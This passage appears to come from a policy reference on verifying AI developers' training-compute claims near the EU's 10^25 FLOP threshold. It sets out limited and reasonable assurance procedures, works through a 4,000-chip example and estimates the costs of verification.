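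Their criteria for choosing a level are still useful. A lower level may be enough when a mistaken audit would do little harm and more confidence would not be worth the expense. A higher level suits risks that worry people more, or cases where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. A developer just below a compute threshold has such an incentive, which also supports a more thorough check near the threshold. But many companies near 10^25 FLOP are probably more than a year behind the leaders, and the recommended minimum would not apply to them.

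"Limited assurance" means something different at AAL-1 than it does in accounting. Under the accounting standards, a verifier giving limited assurance on a compute figure would have to reconcile it with the underlying records and pursue any sign of a material error. An AAL-1 auditor examines a particular AI system, mostly by testing what it can do, and takes the company's statements largely at face value. The auditor could finish without looking at the compute figure. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take compute claims on trust, because tracking compute is technically difficult. They also acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

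The two scales are easier to confuse because their wording overlaps. In the sample AAL-1 conclusion, the auditors report that they "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability, which resembles the negative wording of limited assurance in accounting. A regulator that accepted an AAL-1 report as limited assurance on training compute could end up with a negative statement about something else, such as a dangerous ability.

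Reasonable assurance has no exact equivalent on the scale either. To give a positive opinion on one model's total, a verifier would need at least the compute records and training logs available at AAL-2. But an AAL-2 auditor can't detect undisclosed training runs and assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it, so it could miss work that a developer has hidden. AAL-3 is meant to address most of this problem for a whole company over several years. A verifier checking only one model may not need everything in AAL-3. If it can't get enough evidence that the total is complete, it should decline to give the opinion, and the regulator should not accept the claim.

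### Suitable levels by distance

The table compares a developer's final count with the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The recommended levels are an inference made for this reference, and no law or assurance standard sets them. The lowest boundary is 5 × 10^24 FLOP because a model at the threshold would have that count if an error halved the total.

| Reported FLOP | Distance from the threshold | Suitable level (inference) | Reason |
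| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 or more, and the developer accepts its duties | At or above | None on this point | A more exact count would not change the duties |
| 9.5 × 10^24 to just under 10^25 | Up to 5% below | Reasonable assurance on both the total and its uncertainty; otherwise the developer should notify | Even a 5% error could cross the threshold, so the claim needs unusually precise measurement |
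| 7.7 to 9.5 × 10^24 | 5% to 23% below | Reasonable assurance, with a safety margin of two standard uncertainties | A permitted 30% error could cross the threshold, but good records can often settle the claim |
| 5 to 7.7 × 10^24 | 23% to 50% below | Limited assurance, with set procedures for omissions and chip speeds | Only an error larger than the permitted margin could cross the threshold |
| Under 5 × 10^24 | More than 50% below | None routinely; occasional checks chosen at random | The true amount would have to be more than twice the reported one |

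## Carrying out limited and reasonable assurance on a compute claim

No standard sets out how to check a training compute figure, so this section constructs a procedure from the steps that emissions verifiers follow and the checks that researchers have proposed for AI compute. It applies the procedure to the hypothetical developer with 4,000 chips, which reports 9.57 × 10^24 FLOP, 4.3% below the EU threshold. Reasonable assurance is the suitable level for a figure this close to the threshold, but following the same claim through limited assurance shows which errors the lighter check would miss.

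### What must exist before the work starts

The verifier first needs written criteria. The European Commission's guidelines are the obvious starting point, but Erben and colleagues, in a study published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, would leave out the compute spent generating reusable synthetic data, partly because developers can store such data and train other models on it. Under their rule, unlike the Commission's, the 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP that the developer spent on synthetic text would not count, and omitting it would not be a misstatement. If the developer and verifier had not agreed on the rule, their totals could differ by 29% even if both worked carefully.

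The criteria should also cover attention, operations that the chips repeat to save memory, and work lost when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). They need a cut-off date because any later fine-tuning adds to the total.

The verifier can then set the materiality level. If the claim understated the total by 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, the true total would reach the threshold, so errors that add up to that amount are material. At 40% utilisation, this is about 300,000 chip-hours, out of 6.72 million for the main run.

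The developer also needs a register that records, for each job, the chips used, the start and end times, the input and output checkpoints, and whether the work counts towards the model. The developer should start the register before training begins, since staff may not remember months later why a job ran.

*The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), a biology paper, shows how untidy compute records can be. Its training runs used 17,506 chip-hours, about 10% of them in runs that crashed or failed. Records from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, added 5,585 hours spent running the models. Some other jobs had names too vague to classify, so the paper reports its total of 23,091 hours as a lower bound. A lower bound is enough for a biology paper, but a developer just below a threshold has to show that its total is no higher than it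 reported.

Finally, the developer and verifier need to agree access terms that protect trade secrets. Erben and colleagues note that developers may consider a model's design and the size of its dataset more sensitive than utilisation. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes several protections for sensitive material, including tiered access, time limits and a "clean room" from which nobody can export data. The verifier's accountants might see only invoices and policies, while two of its engineers examine the logs and the model's design in the clean room and take away only totals. The terms should also let the regulator inspect the verifier's file, as it can in the EU carbon market. If necessary, the inspection could take place on the developer's premises.

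Gomez and colleagues also mention that some internal audit standards allow limited assurance when the auditor has limited access to evidence. That would be a bad rule for compute claims, because a developer could get the easier check by withholding its logs. The ISO standard for greenhouse gas reports forbids verifiers from lowering the level of assurance because their access to evidence is limited.

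### The procedures side by side

| Evidence | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews | Ask the staff who trained the model, prepared the data and manage the chips | Also check their answers against records |
| Calculation | Repeat it and compare its inputs with the register | Also trace the inputs to their source |
| Hardware-based and architecture-based estimates | Compare them and ask about differences | Recalculate each from separate evidence and explain any difference |
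| Plausibility | Compare utilisation, duration and the model's abilities with those of similar models | Use the same checks to decide where to test more |
| Job records and controls | Ask how the developer keeps the register | Test entries against the scheduler, and test who can change or delete them |
| Cloud bills | No requirement | Obtain them from the provider and match them to jobs |
| Energy data | No requirement | Check chip-hours against meter readings |
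| Token counts | Ask for the total and the number of passes | Recount from the training logs, source by source |
| Cluster time | No requirement | Reconcile all of it with all declared uses |

### Limited assurance on the 4,000-chip run

The verifier would interview the engineers who ran the training, and separately the people who prepared the data, manage the chips and pay for them, because each may know only part of what went into the model. It would ask how the developer arrived at 40% utilisation, which number format the chips used, whether another model wrote any of the training text, and what happened to the model after the main run.

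It would then repeat the multiplication and look for the 6.72 million chip-hours in the register. The short architecture formula gives 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, within 0.3% of the reported figure. A verifier should be a little suspicious of such close agreement, which suggests that the developer may have derived one estimate from the other. Erben and colleagues present 23 models whose developers disclosed enough to use both methods, and the two estimates typically differed by a factor of about 1.4.

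Plausibility checks would find large errors but could not show whether this model is above or below the threshold. According to Erben and colleagues, utilisation in language model training is typically between 20% and 60%. For this run, that range gives between 4.8 × 10^24 and 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the answers fitted together, the verifier could stop there. It would have relied almost entirely on information from the developer.

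### Reasonable assurance on the same run

For reasonable assurance, the verifier would trace jobs from the register to the scheduler's logs to confirm that the listed work took place. It would also trace jobs from the logs back to the register to find work that the developer left out. Since a few jobs use most of the compute, the verifier should check every large job and sample the small ones.

A verifier may have too many individual chip logs to read. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for utilisation and running time. They estimate that in a run on 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes. At the same failure rate per chip, the 4,000-chip run would fail about every 12 hours, or about 130 times in 70 days. A verifier could examine a good sample of the restarts after these failures and check how the developer counted the lost work.

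The verifier would next check the controls on the register, including who can delete a job record or relabel a training job as an evaluation, whether the system records changes, and whether staff followed the labelling rules throughout the run. If any engineer can delete or relabel jobs, the register is weak evidence.

Cloud bills are valuable evidence because another company produces them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a similar check for enforcing American export controls. A cloud provider would add up the compute in each customer's jobs and compare the total with the chip-hours it billed. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as novel and of medium effectiveness, and warn that a customer could spread its work over several providers. The verifier should therefore use the developer's payment records to list every supplier of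 compute, then get the bills directly from each. A developer that owns its chips has no such bills, so the verifier would need purchase records and a physical count instead.

Energy data are a rougher check on chip-hours. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws an illustrative 1.2 kilowatts, the main run should use about 8 gigawatt-hours. A meter reading of 11 gigawatt-hours would need an explanation. But power use varies too much for meter readings to show whether utilisation was 40% or 42%.

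To determine utilisation, the verifier could have the developer repeat a short stretch of training. After the run, the verifier would choose two neighbouring checkpoints at random, and the developer would retrain the model from the first to the second while software counted the operations. For this kind of evidence, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) requires that running the declared work produces the claimed result and that faking the declaration without doing the work is impractical. Chips often round numbers slightly differently on each run, so the retrained checkpoint may not match the original exactly, but a close match should be enough for counting operations.

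The last test is to account for all the time on all the clusters, which researchers call compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe it as showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) applies the same idea to a FLOP threshold, with verified workloads that add up to the data centres' full capacity. Suppose the developer rented its 4,000 chips for 120 days.

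| Use of the cluster | Chip-hours |
| --- | --- |
| Main training run | 6,720,000 |
| Smaller experiments | 1,450,000 |
| Serving customers | 900,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 780,000 |
| Evaluations and safety tests | 620,000 |
| Unexplained | 1,050,000 |
| Total rented | 11,520,000 |

At 40% utilisation, the unexplained hours are enough for 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, more than three times the materiality level. The verifier can't give a clean opinion until it knows how the chips were used in those hours. It also has to test the explained hours, because a developer could record training time as idle time. Power readings help, since idle chips draw much less power than chips in training.

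### The Joint Research Centre study's options

Erben and colleagues wrote for a regulator, not a verifier, and their list includes measures that no private firm could take.

| Option | What it could reveal | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare hardware-based and architecture-based estimates, and perhaps one from energy use | Under-reporting | Honest estimates can differ twofold; the developer supplies the data |
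| Data from cloud providers | The type and size of a customer's jobs | Simple methods give only an upper bound; legal access is uncertain; about 75% of data centres are outside Europe |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Who could be training an undeclared model | Needs cooperation from other countries |
| A map of large clusters | Who owns enough chips | Most clusters and chip sellers are outside the EU; monitoring can be intrusive |
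| Compute inferred from a model's performance | Models that are too capable for their reported compute | Efficient training looks the same as under-reporting |
| Protected whistleblowers | Almost any violation | Somebody who knows has to come forward |
| Monitoring built into chips | Both under-reporting and undeclared runs | The technology is not available and would need worldwide adoption |

They consider the first option highly feasible, because the AI Act already lets the authority request the necessary information. But they would treat a difference between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance on its own only if it exceeded a factor of ten. If the 4,000-chip developer reported 9.57 × 10^24 FLOP and its other estimate came to 9 × 10^25, the difference would still be less than a factor of ten.

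The tenfold test makes sense for an accusation, since outsiders who must guess some of the inputs can easily be wrong by a factor of two. It is far too loose for accepting a claim near the threshold. A verifier with the full records should expect the estimates to agree within a few percent, and should keep asking questions if they don't. Even then, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, comparing a developer's own figures cannot detect fraud, because a dishonest developer can make them agree.

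Averaging the estimates with the harmonic mean, as they recommend, also works badly near a threshold because it leans towards the smaller number. If the two estimates were 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the harmonic mean would be 9.9 × 10^24, just below the threshold, while the ordinary average would be 1.05 × 10^25. A verifier should find out why the estimates differ before anyone averages them.

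### What newer technical evidence could add

A zero-knowledge proof lets an outsider confirm that a computation followed stated rules without seeing the private data in it. For training compute claims, it could remove much of the need to trust logs. The obstacle is the time needed to produce the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If that ratio held for full training, proving every step of a 70-day run would take the same chips about 190 years.

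One way around this is to prove only a random sample of steps. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a developer publish digital fingerprints of its training plan, data and starting model, and then of intermediate results as training proceeds. An auditor would pick steps at random, and the developer would have to prove that those steps match the fingerprints. Each proof would also update a running FLOP count and fail if the count passed a declared limit. The three researchers estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training.

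That would be close to ideal evidence for a compute threshold, but nobody has built it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the step in which a model learns from its errors, for a model with at least a million parameters. They say nobody has done this yet, and that failure would require redesigning the protocol. The design covers only the initial training of dense models, so it would leave out later reinforcement learning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates cryptographic proof of training as "requires R&D".

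Other proofs require less computation because they establish less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves properties of a finished model without repeating its training. Such a proof may be useful for assessing how well the model performs, but it does not show how many operations the training took.

Signed training records are closer to being usable. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which software records each update to the model in a chain of signed entries, and a checker occasionally has the developer replay one. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and at the largest size training took at most 1.19 times as long. At that rate, the 4,000-chip run would take about 83 days instead of 70. The records certify data and updates, not FLOP, but a verifier could use them to confirm the token count. The working version depends on the developer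 being unable to tamper with the recording software. For now, a verifier could accept such records as strong supporting evidence but would still need bills and job logs.

### Three errors under each level

The developer derived its 40% utilisation from the short architecture formula, which leaves out attention. If attention adds 4.7%, true utilisation is 42% and the total is 1.005 × 10^25 FLOP. In a limited engagement, the two estimates agree because both omit attention. The verifier may notice this if it asks where the 40% came from, and can then quickly add attention to the formula, but it will miss the error if it accepts "we measured it" as an answer. In a reasonable engagement, the repeated stretch of training gives a direct count of operations, so the verifier should find the missing ones. The total is so close to 10^25 that the verifier may be unable to say for certain whether the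 model is above or below it, but it can no longer support the claim of 9.57 × 10^24, and the developer should notify the Commission.

**Omitted synthetic data.** The developer left out its synthetic data. It had kept 2 trillion tokens and deleted 18 trillion. In a limited engagement, whether the verifier learns about the deleted tokens depends on whom it asks. The engineers who ran the main training know only about the 2 trillion tokens they received, and counting just those would leave the total below the threshold. Somebody on the data team might mention the other 18 trillion, and the verifier is much more likely to hear about them if it asks a standard question about discarded samples.

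For reasonable assurance, the verifier would recount the tokens by source and trace the synthetic ones to the jobs that produced them. If those jobs ran at 20% utilisation on the same type of chip, the 2 trillion tokens should have taken about 390,000 chip-hours, but the bills would show 3.9 million. That tenfold gap is hard to overlook, even though the files were deleted. The evidence is weaker if the developer bought the text from another company's model, because the bill may list only tokens and the other company may keep the model's size secret.

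After the main run, another team used 1.05 million chip-hours to improve the model with reinforcement learning but never entered the work in the register. At 40% utilisation, the extra training brings the total to about 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP. A limited assurance verifier would compare the reported figure with a register that omits the same work, and would probably sign off unless somebody mentioned the later training.

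The reasonable assurance verifier would find the hours in its reconciliation and should be able to trace them to the team through the scheduler's logs. It could also compare a digital fingerprint of the released model with one of the last checkpoint in the register. If they differ, somebody changed the model after that checkpoint. This test works even if the extra training happened on a cluster unknown to the verifier, provided that the verifier can trust the fingerprints. But if the undeclared run produced a separate, undisclosed model, an engagement on the released model's total might not reveal it.

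### Conclusions a verifier could sign

Suppose that another developer reports the same 9.57 × 10^24 FLOP, with a standard uncertainty of 2%, and that the verifier finds none of these errors. After limited assurance, it could sign this:

> Based on the procedures listed in this report ...

After reasonable assurance, it could sign this:

> In our opinion, the statement that training Model X up to 30 September 2026 took 9.57 × 10^24 FLOP, with a standard uncertainty of 2%, is prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with the attached criteria. We treated an understatement as material if correcting it would raise the total to 10^25 FLOP. We reconciled all time on the clusters listed in the annex with the developer's declared uses. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and properly done work may miss deliberate concealment.

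Both drafts give the unrounded figure and its cut-off date, and neither mentions the developer's legal duties. The verifier reports on the number, and the regulator applies its own safety margin when deciding whether to accept the claim.

If the verifier lacks the evidence to give an opinion, the regulator could make a conservative estimate, as in the carbon market. Assuming 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, would put the 4,000-chip run at 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, so a developer with poor records would have to improve them or accept the duties.

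### What else a regulator would need

Neither level rules out deliberate concealment or undeclared runs. A verifier works with the clusters and records it knows about and has no power to search for others. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) distinguishes correctness (whether known chips are doing what their owner declared) from completeness (whether all the chips are accounted for). Assurance mainly addresses correctness, although the bills and the reconciliation give some evidence of completeness within one company.

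For the rest, a regulator needs sources independent of the developer. It should be able to obtain data from cloud providers, know who owns large clusters, and send its own inspectors. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for many kinds of claim, whereas most of the technical methods they reviewed still needed years of development. Employees can also explain what a job was for, which is often unclear from a log.

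Power meters outside the developer's control may eventually help. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that such meters could detect most hidden training runs, but their data were simulated, so the method is not ready for use in the field. Experts disagree more sharply about monitoring built into hardware. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, estimates for a system that rival states could use range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". A regulator checking companies under its own law has an easier task than rival states, because it can demand records and punish false answers.

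## What assurance on a compute claim would cost

There seems to be no published price for assurance on a training compute figure. The commitments in the White House accord with leading developers list deadlines but no fees. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), nothing sets a date by which the companies' external auditors must finish.

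The nearest published figures are for AI safety audits. Brundage and colleagues "loosely estimate", with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These audits cover much more than a single number, so the cost of assuring a compute claim has to be estimated by adding up the costs of its parts.

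### Day rates

A verifier would need ordinary auditors to check contracts, bills and controls, and AI specialists to check training logs and token counts. There are also no published day rates for this work, but salaries and budgets give a rough idea of the cost.

An estimate of what auditors would charge can start from the $122,000 salary of a nuclear cybersecurity analyst, which *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) uses to measure how specialised that job is. If a firm charges two to three times salary to cover overheads and unbilled time, and a year has 220 working days, the rate is about $1,100 to $1,700 a day.

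The best clue to the specialists' rates is the budget of AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes AI auditing but does no audits itself. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that it was seeking $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations. That is about $464,000 per person per year, including all the institute's other expenses. A firm with the same costs would have to charge about $2,100 a day if it billed every working day, and $4,200 if it billed half of them. Kahn also notes that AI companies lure away many of the few people with the right skills, which makes the higher rate more believable.

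At the lower rate, $300,000 pays for about 140 specialist days, and $600,000 pays for about the same number at the higher rate. That is seven people working for four weeks, a plausible team for an AAL-1 audit, so the rates are at least consistent with the estimate by Brundage and colleagues.

### An estimate for each level

The day counts below are assumptions based on the procedures for the 4,000-chip run. In the low case for reasonable assurance, the specialists spend eight days tracing jobs between the register and the scheduler's logs, seven accounting for cluster time, five recounting tokens, three on utilisation and two on the report. In the high case, the developer used several cloud providers and kept a poor register.

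| | Limited, low | Limited, high | Reasonable, low | Reasonable, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor days | 10 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Specialist days | 5 | 15 | 25 | 80 |
| Cost of the verifier's staff | $21,500 | $97,000 | $85,500 | $455,000 |
| Secure access | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer's staff days | 5 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Cost of the developer's staff | $10,500 | $84,000 | $42,000 | $420,000 |
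| Total | $32,000 | $191,000 | $137,500 | $975,000 |

The amounts for secure access are guesses. At the low end, the verifier works in an ordinary meeting room on the developer's premises. At the high end, the developer sets up an isolated room with monitored computers and copies the logs onto them. The table uses the specialist rates for the developer's engineers and leaves out any extra the verifier might charge for the risk of being sued.

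The developer's own work could cost nearly as much as the verifier's, depending partly on the criteria. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want developers to produce an itemised report that justifies every estimate and exemption. They would also count almost all the compute a project uses, including compute used on model versions the developer discarded. Counting this broadly would make verification cheaper, because the verifier could start from the bills and would have fewer exclusions to dispute. But it would also raise the totals. In the 4,000-chip example, counting the 1.45 million chip-hours of smaller experiments would add 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP and put the developer over the EU threshold.

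Brundage and colleagues think automation could make auditing cheaper over time, although using more computing power for audits might offset the saving. Matching thousands of job records to a register takes up a good part of the specialists' time here and is an obvious candidate for automation.

### Why the gap between levels could be wider than for emissions

In the table, the verifier's staff cost four to nearly five times as much for reasonable assurance as for limited assurance. In the SEC's estimates for emissions reports, the ratio was about 1.6.

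The fees for limited and reasonable assurance differ more for a compute claim than for an emissions report partly because a compute claim has few sites and one main figure. At a company with dozens of plants, both levels require a lot of the same work, which keeps their fees close. A limited engagement on a compute claim can be very small, since it consists mostly of interviews and a recalculation. Reasonable assurance adds the expensive parts, which are scarce experts and confidential records.

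The ratio is only as reliable as the assumed days, though. If the first few engagements each needed another 20 specialist days, at either level, to settle criteria that no standard yet provides, the ratio would fall to about 2 in the low case and 3 in the high one. Early clients might therefore find reasonable assurance better value than later clients would, because they would have to pay for those extra days whichever level they chose.

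A shortage of specialists may also matter less for compute claims than for safety audits. If 20 developers a year needed reasonable assurance and each engagement took 80 specialist days, the total would be 1,600 days, or the work of a little over seven full-time specialists. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. A compute verifier could also recruit engineers who have run large clusters, even if they know nothing about dangerous capabilities.

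### Repeating part of the training run

The table leaves out one optional test, repeating a stretch of the training run. Repeating 1% of a 10^25 FLOP run takes 10^23 FLOP. An H100 chip at 40% utilisation performs about 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the test needs about 70,000 chip-hours, compared with about 7 million for the full run. A developer that still had its 4,000 chips could finish in under 18 hours.

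At the illustrative $2 an hour used earlier, the test would cost about $140,000, but current rents are higher. The latest rental price comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines prices from many cloud companies with a survey of contracts, and that index is slightly lower. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) shows how much the measured price depends on whether one uses completed rentals or advertised rates.

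| H100 price per hour | What the price measures | Repeating 1% | Full run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2.74 | Completed rentals, mid-October 2026 | $192,000 | $19.2 million |
| $2.82 | SemiAnalysis index, undated | $198,000 | $19.8 million |
| $2.95 | Implied rental price, 28 November | $207,000 | $20.7 million |
| $3.53 | Median advertised rate, mid-October | $248,000 | $24.8 million |

At $2.95, the test would more than double the cost of reasonable assurance in the low case. A verifier rarely needs to repeat that much of the run. Repeating 0.1% costs about $21,000 and should be plenty for counting the operations in a training step. Splitting that 0.1% into several short stretches from different parts of the run would be better, because developers often switch to longer passages late in training, which take more operations per token. The share should also shrink as runs grow, because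 repeating 1% of a run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cost $2.1 million and reveal little more.

### Compared with the training run, the duties and the fine

The chips for a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $20.7 million to rent at the latest price. Limited assurance would add between 0.2% and 0.9% to that, and reasonable assurance between 0.7% and 4.7%. Assurance is a smaller share of the model's total cost, which includes more than rent for the main run. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, but Casper and colleagues point out that this left out the cost of training the "teacher" model it learned from.

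It is more important to compare the cost of assurance with what a developer saves by staying below the threshold and avoiding the duties that apply above it. Published estimates of the cost of these duties are also hard to find, so this estimate is rough too. Suppose a developer above the threshold needs between two and ten specialists to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report incidents, at AVERI's figure of $464,000 a year each. Suppose it also pays for one outside evaluation a year at the price of an AAL-1 audit. (The EU's code of practice expects signatories to get independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors.) The total is between $1.2 million and $5.2 million a year, before any spending on better security or any loss from a delayed release.

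On these numbers, even the most expensive check is worth buying if the alternative is to accept the duties. Reasonable assurance in the high case plus the 1% test costs about $1.18 million, just under the lowest cost of complying for one year. A developer that trains several models a year near the threshold might not save money, because each claim needs its own check while one team can handle the duties for all the models.

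By the same numbers, a regulator can't rely on developers to buy assurance voluntarily. The maximum fine under the AI Act is €15 million or more, but a developer will also consider how likely it is to be fined. In the earlier illustration with a precise estimate, reasonable assurance cut the chance of a wrong claim from 23% to 7%. If the AI Office discovered one wrong claim in ten and fined the developer €5 million, assurance would save the developer an average of 0.16 × 0.1 × €5 million, or €80,000. That is less than the low-case cost of $137,500, treating euros and dollars as equal. With a €15 million fine, the saving would be €240,000, which is more than the low-case cost but far less than the high-case cost.

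These sums also exclude the cost to the developer if the verifier finds an error. The developer then has to take on duties costing more than $1 million a year, which it might have avoided if it had not sought assurance.

### Who should pay

The case for charging the developer is that it benefits from the claim and controls how much the check costs. A developer that keeps a good register from the first day could pay several hundred thousand dollars less than one that doesn't. If someone else paid the full cost, the developer would have less reason to keep good records.

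When the developer also chooses the verifier, Stein and colleagues expect the verifier to be lenient because it wants to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping" and list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, business customers, industry levies and funds run by a regulator. They don't recommend any one of these, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

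Insurers are a poor fit for this job. They have good reason to want an accurate estimate of the harm a model might do, but a model trained with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 0.99 × 10^25, so the exact count matters mostly to the regulator.

The regulator could do the checks itself. After comparing nine auditing regimes in other industries, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations that need deep access to a model, and suggest that private firms under public oversight may be more efficient at governance and security audits. A compute claim falls between these two, because much of the work is ordinary record-checking but the records are among the developer's most sensitive. Stein and colleagues also think public bodies in large jurisdictions may need hundreds of auditing staff, while the AI Office's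 model evaluation unit had 36 people in July.

Having the developer pay and the regulator appoint the verifier from an approved list would be a sensible compromise. The payment could go through a fund, so that the verifier never negotiates its fee with the company it is checking. Public tendering is slower and less flexible, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, and it would delay a developer waiting to release a model. The regulator could reduce the delay by agreeing framework contracts with several firms in advance.

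### Smaller developers and companies that modify models

The burden would fall mostly on smaller developers. The leading companies accept that their largest models are above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so they would pay nothing to prove otherwise. Companies with models near the threshold would pay, and much of the cost is the same regardless of company size.

The next table compares the estimates with the rent, at $2.95 an hour, for several amounts of training. The last two rows are the limits for a company that modifies a model without knowing how much compute was used to train the original.

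| Training | Chip rent | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 FLOP | $207 million | Under 0.1% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 10^25 FLOP | $20.7 million | 0.2–0.9% | 0.7–4.7% |
| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, original with systemic risk | $6.9 million | 0.5–2.8% | 2–14% |
| 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, other general-purpose original | $69,000 | 46–277% | 2 to 14 times the rent |

A company that can spend $20.7 million on chips can probably afford even the high case, though it may object to the expense. Brundage and colleagues worry that small start-ups might drop a product because they lack the capacity for even a low-level audit. A developer near the threshold would be more likely to drop a product because of the duties themselves, which cost more than the check.

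The high cases in the last row are unrealistic because a small run produces few records, but even a cheap engagement for reasonable assurance would cost twice as much as the training. The duties are also lighter, since the original model does not pose systemic risk. A regulator should not ask for assurance on these claims and could instead accept a signed calculation with the chip bills attached.

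Companies that modify a model with systemic risk face an extra expense, because their limit is a third of the original model's compute. Checking that figure separately for every modifier would be wasteful, and the original developer has little reason to admit a verifier hired by another company. The developer could instead have one figure assured and publish it, without revealing the exact total. A modifier only has to know that its own training used less than a third of the original compute, so an assured statement that the original took at least 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough for any company that added less than about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If reasonable assurance on that statement cost $500,000 and 50 companies relied on it, the cost would be $10,000 per company.
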